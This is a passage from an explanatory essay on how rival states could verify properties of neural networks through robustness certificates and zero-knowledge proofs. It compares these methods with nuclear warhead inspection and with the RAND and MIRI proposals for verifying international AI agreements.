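so it never comes closer than 100 metres.

The world model matters as much as the certificate. If the ship sails towards the boat at 5 metres per second, it covers another 100 metres in the 20 seconds the boat takes to stop, and the two collide even though the certificate is still true.

With only two inputs, the owner can cover the whole region instead of a sample, which prevents it from presenting only favourable inputs. Dividing the region into steps of 2 metres and 0.5 metres per second gives 2,000 boxes. PANDA takes 43 seconds per box for a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and at that rate the boat's proofs would take about a day on one core. The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs, however. Five inputs with 20 intervals each would give 3.2 million boxes and take more than four years on one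 core.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely write specifications for automated controllers, such as avoiding collisions or keeping a drone within a safe region. They rank specifications and verifiers on separate scales. By their criteria, a CROWN certificate with sound rounding would reach about level 9 of 10 for verification, because it rules out any violation in the input region it covers. The specification it verifies would reach only level 3 of 7, because it is a hand-written rule about a limited property.

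They also show that if the world model has at most a probability $p$ of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for $n$ steps is safe with probability at least $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at one in 10,000 and one step per second, this lower limit falls to about 70 per cent after an hour.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect such proofs to help rivals cooperate, because each side could check them without much trust in the other. They draw a comparison with nuclear treaties, which states ratified partly because they could verify each other's conduct. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, calling mathematical proof the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. They want powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof of compliance, and they suggest that such hardware could also check zero-knowledge proofs.

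But Tegmark and Omohundro expect the programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. AI would discover a method and then turn it into code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a tool extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add numbers. His team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. If AI developers took this route, rivals would have more use for zero-knowledge proofs about secret software, like those of Giacobbe, Swales and Yang, than for PANDA.

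### Properties without a formal definition

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that in the near term, formal proofs will not provide strong guarantees against the most serious threats. A proof is about symbols, so it is only as good as the description of the world it starts from. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not cause the Mars rover Perseverance's landing software to fail. But according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, and the tool did not address the rest.

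For some threats, nobody can yet write an adequate description. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Misinformation is hard even to define, because a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar objection about DNA. It adds that formally verified software could not compete with generally capable AI, which would matter to a state that feared falling behind.

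A reader commenting on Dickson's essay objects that he attacks the boldest claims and then treats more modest ones as if they were the same. Dalrymple and colleagues do suggest checking whether a DNA sequence is harmful, but they also propose DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a synthesizer only has to refuse sequences on an agreed list, so nobody has to simulate a body. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but not for new ones.

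Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that measurable substitutes for it can fail. A substitute may track harm well until someone tries to optimise it. A treaty would give each state a reason to optimise it, by building systems that satisfy the written rule but keep the ability the rule was meant to prevent.

Dickson also objects that nobody can confirm that a proof describes the machine in front of them or the chatbot they are using. He concludes that proofs about deployed systems would need continuous physical inspection. This objection has been much weaker for chatbots since 2024, because a proof of inference can now link each reply to a committed model. It still applies to physical machines, including the patrol boat.

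### A classifier in an early-warning system

An early-warning classifier is harder to specify than the boat's controller, because nobody can define a missile launch in terms of pixel values. The two states can still agree on a set of labelled images and require that small changes to those images don't alter the classifier's answer.

Suppose one state's satellites watch a rival's missile fields, and the state uses a neural network to sort each image into "launch" or "no launch". The rival fears that a false alarm could start a war. After the state has committed to the network, the rival supplies 300 images of harmless scenes, such as fires and sunlight on clouds. The state then proves for every image that changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, cannot make the network answer "launch".

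| What the rival learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise of up to 0.1 per pixel can't turn these scenes into alarms | Whether one faulty pixel can, if its value jumps from 0.3 to 1 |
| The network labels all 300 scenes correctly | Whether it also does so for kinds of scene that the test left out |
| With 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 1 per cent of similar images lack a certificate | Whether the remaining images include the ones most likely to cause a false alarm |
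| One committed network passed every test | How many alarms officers need, and from which other sensors, before they act |

Even the 1 per cent limit is weak for a system that runs continuously. At one image every ten seconds, the network processes about 3.2 million images a year, so more than 31,000 could lack a certificate. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one image a year lacks one, the owner would have to certify about 9.5 million images without a failure. That is three times as many images as the system processes in a year, and certifying them would take 1,000 cores about 25 days for a network like PANDA's largest.

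The owner could instead certify every image as it arrives, which would keep only about 23 cores busy. But each image would then be part of a public statement, so the rival would learn what the satellites photograph and where their coverage has gaps. The owner could hide the images behind commitments, but then the rival couldn't tell whether the images were real.

A state could pass the rival's test with a network that always answers "no launch" and then use a different one, so a pass means little without proof that the tested network is the one in use.

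### When robustness alarms a rival

The same owner could certify images of real launches, to prove that small changes never turn "launch" into "no launch". This would show that the rival can't hide an attack by altering its missiles' appearance within the certified limits. Certificates for harmless scenes, which have the same form, instead make an accidental war less likely.

A rival that doesn't plan to attack might welcome an accepted certificate, since an owner that trusts its sensors may feel less pressure to react to a doubtful signal. But the owner might also rely on the network so much that it removes human checks. If the certified network guides missiles to their targets, the rival learns mainly that some of its decoys and camouflage won't work, and it might respond by building better decoys or more weapons.

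To avoid this, the two states could agree to certify only harmless scenes, but they would have to agree before the owner runs any tests. If the owner made that choice alone, the rival might conclude that the network is bad at recognising launches and that a disguised attack could succeed.

The owner might also want to keep the rival uncertain. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) notes that a state undergoing nuclear inspections might occasionally fail a test on purpose, as a threat or to maintain uncertainty. It recalls that Saddam Hussein said he wanted his neighbours to think he had nuclear weapons. With CROWN, an owner could fail on purpose without arousing suspicion, because CROWN often fails to certify robust inputs.

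### Zero-knowledge checks on nuclear warheads

The exercise concerned a proposal to use zero-knowledge methods on real warheads. An inspector can't take a neutron image of a warhead, because the image would reveal its secret design. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to show that a warhead matches a reference warhead without revealing an image of either. They developed the idea further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

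In the later version, the host state preloads the detector with a negative of the reference warhead's image. If both sides have agreed that every pixel should end at 5,000 counts, and the reference warhead lets 1,200 neutrons through to one pixel, the host starts that pixel at 3,800. A matching warhead brings it to about 5,000, like every other pixel, so the inspector sees a uniform image that contains no design information. A fake that lets 1,500 neutrons through brings the pixel to 5,300. Random variation is only about $\sqrt{5000}\approx71$ counts, so the inspector can detect the 300-count difference.

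The host could try to cheat by preparing one detector for the real warhead and another for the fake, so the inspector decides at the last moment which detector to use on which object. A cheating host therefore has at most an even chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a 3 per cent chance over five rounds. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95 per cent after five rounds. Luck and colleagues' commit-sample-prove protocol for neural networks uses the same principle. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later showed that the comparison works on physical objects, according to the Cosmos article *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

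The main advantage of warhead inspection over a robustness certificate is that the inspector tests the thing a treaty would count. When Glaser and colleagues wrote, agreements between the United States and Russia limited deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors could track by counting silos, submarines and bombers. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory expected the next round of negotiations to require checks on individual warheads. Under such a treaty, both sides would need to know whether an object due for destruction is a real warhead, and a match with a genuine reference warhead shows this directly. Robustness would matter in the same way only if a treaty set a rule about it.

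The reference is also the method's weak point. Marleau and colleagues observe that every object a state presents could match the reference and still be an empty container. Someone has to authenticate the reference by other means, for example by taking a warhead from a deployed missile and guarding it from then on. Matching is easy for neural networks because a commitment already identifies the exact weights. It is harder to show what the reference network does, and a robustness certificate covers only a small part of that.

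Inspectors can instead test warheads for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Glaser and colleagues warn that a host who knows the fixed thresholds also knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go undetected. A robustness test with a published radius has the same weakness. An owner who knows that the test covers changes of up to 0.1 also knows that it won't detect a hidden reaction to a larger change.

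One advantage of a digital proof such as a PANDA certificate is that any country can check the file, although it must also accept the commitment and the choice of test inputs. Marleau and colleagues point out that in arms control, other countries also want evidence that the two sides aren't colluding. In a traditional interactive zero-knowledge proof, the checker can't convince those countries, because it could have invented the record of the exchange.

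### How proofs compare with monitoring and inspection

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide verification into four tasks. Zero-knowledge proofs could help mainly with two of them:

| What the states must verify | What a zero-knowledge proof could contribute |
|---|---|
| The owner's declared training and use of AI took place as described | Proofs that answers came from the declared model |
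| The declared models have the required properties | Robustness certificates and proofs of test scores |
| Known data centres do no undeclared work | Little, beyond accounting for some of the chips' time |
| There are no hidden data centres | Nothing |

A state that wants to cheat will do so in the way least likely to be caught. If inspectors would notice a false claim about a declared model 90 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 per cent of the time, the state will build the data centre, even if the certificates for its declared models are perfect.

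Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The six do not include zero-knowledge proofs or inspections for hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues treat these inspections as a supplement because states could build data centres underwater or spread the work over many small sites.

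They compare the layers' strengths without ranking them from best to worst. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are the most ready to use, although their effectiveness is uncertain. Chip features could offer the clearest view of what a chip computes, but they have serious security problems. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million of them could cost $120 billion.

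Baker and colleagues rely on trusted hardware to protect secrets. In one arrangement, much like Tinfoil's clean room, the checking state supplies and guards a small group of computers, while the owner controls everything that leaves the room. The computers could run a certifier, as well as tests for properties that nobody has formally specified, such as whether a model gives useful help with weapons. Citing the Oxford Martin School's work, Baker and colleagues suggest that if human auditors had to examine the model, volunteers might even agree to physical isolation so that they couldn't carry secrets out.

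A zero-knowledge certificate needs no shared room or trusted chips, which could be decisive for states that refuse to admit each other's inspectors. However, states can't yet use one on the models that these studies mainly address. Baker and colleagues cover work that takes thousands of advanced chips several months, whereas the networks that PANDA can certify would run on a phone. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could miss narrow military uses, for which small-scale AI may often be enough. Staff would also be a weaker safeguard for small systems, because a handful of people could build a small classifier, while OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4 and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini.

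Certificates could therefore be most useful for small military systems that compute monitoring would miss, but these systems are also the easiest to replace with an undeclared copy.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also concentrates on computing power. Its goals are to locate AI chips, verify that known chips aren't running a large training run, and confirm that the results of model evaluations are authentic. Zero-knowledge proofs of test scores could help with the last goal. Ideally, states might approve a model based on a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe. But according to the report, AI safety is too poorly understood for that, so the report uses limits on training computation as a substitute.

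Baker and colleagues also warn that a state can obey a limit on training computation or test scores without removing the danger the limit is meant to address. Such limits, like robustness certificates, test a proxy for what a rival cares about. But a limit on computation does restrict the most powerful models, if only roughly, whereas a model with any level of capability can be locally robust.

Zhong and colleagues write that regulators and customers increasingly want formal guarantees of robustness. When a certificate is missing, a domestic regulator can often demand more information or keep the product off the market. Between states, the treaty would have to specify the consequences.

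Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Applying that rule to CROWN certificates would be unfair, because an honest owner may be unable to produce one. It would be better for the rival to ask for the result of a stronger certifier run on a jointly guarded computer. If the owner refused that too, the rival would have better grounds for suspicion.
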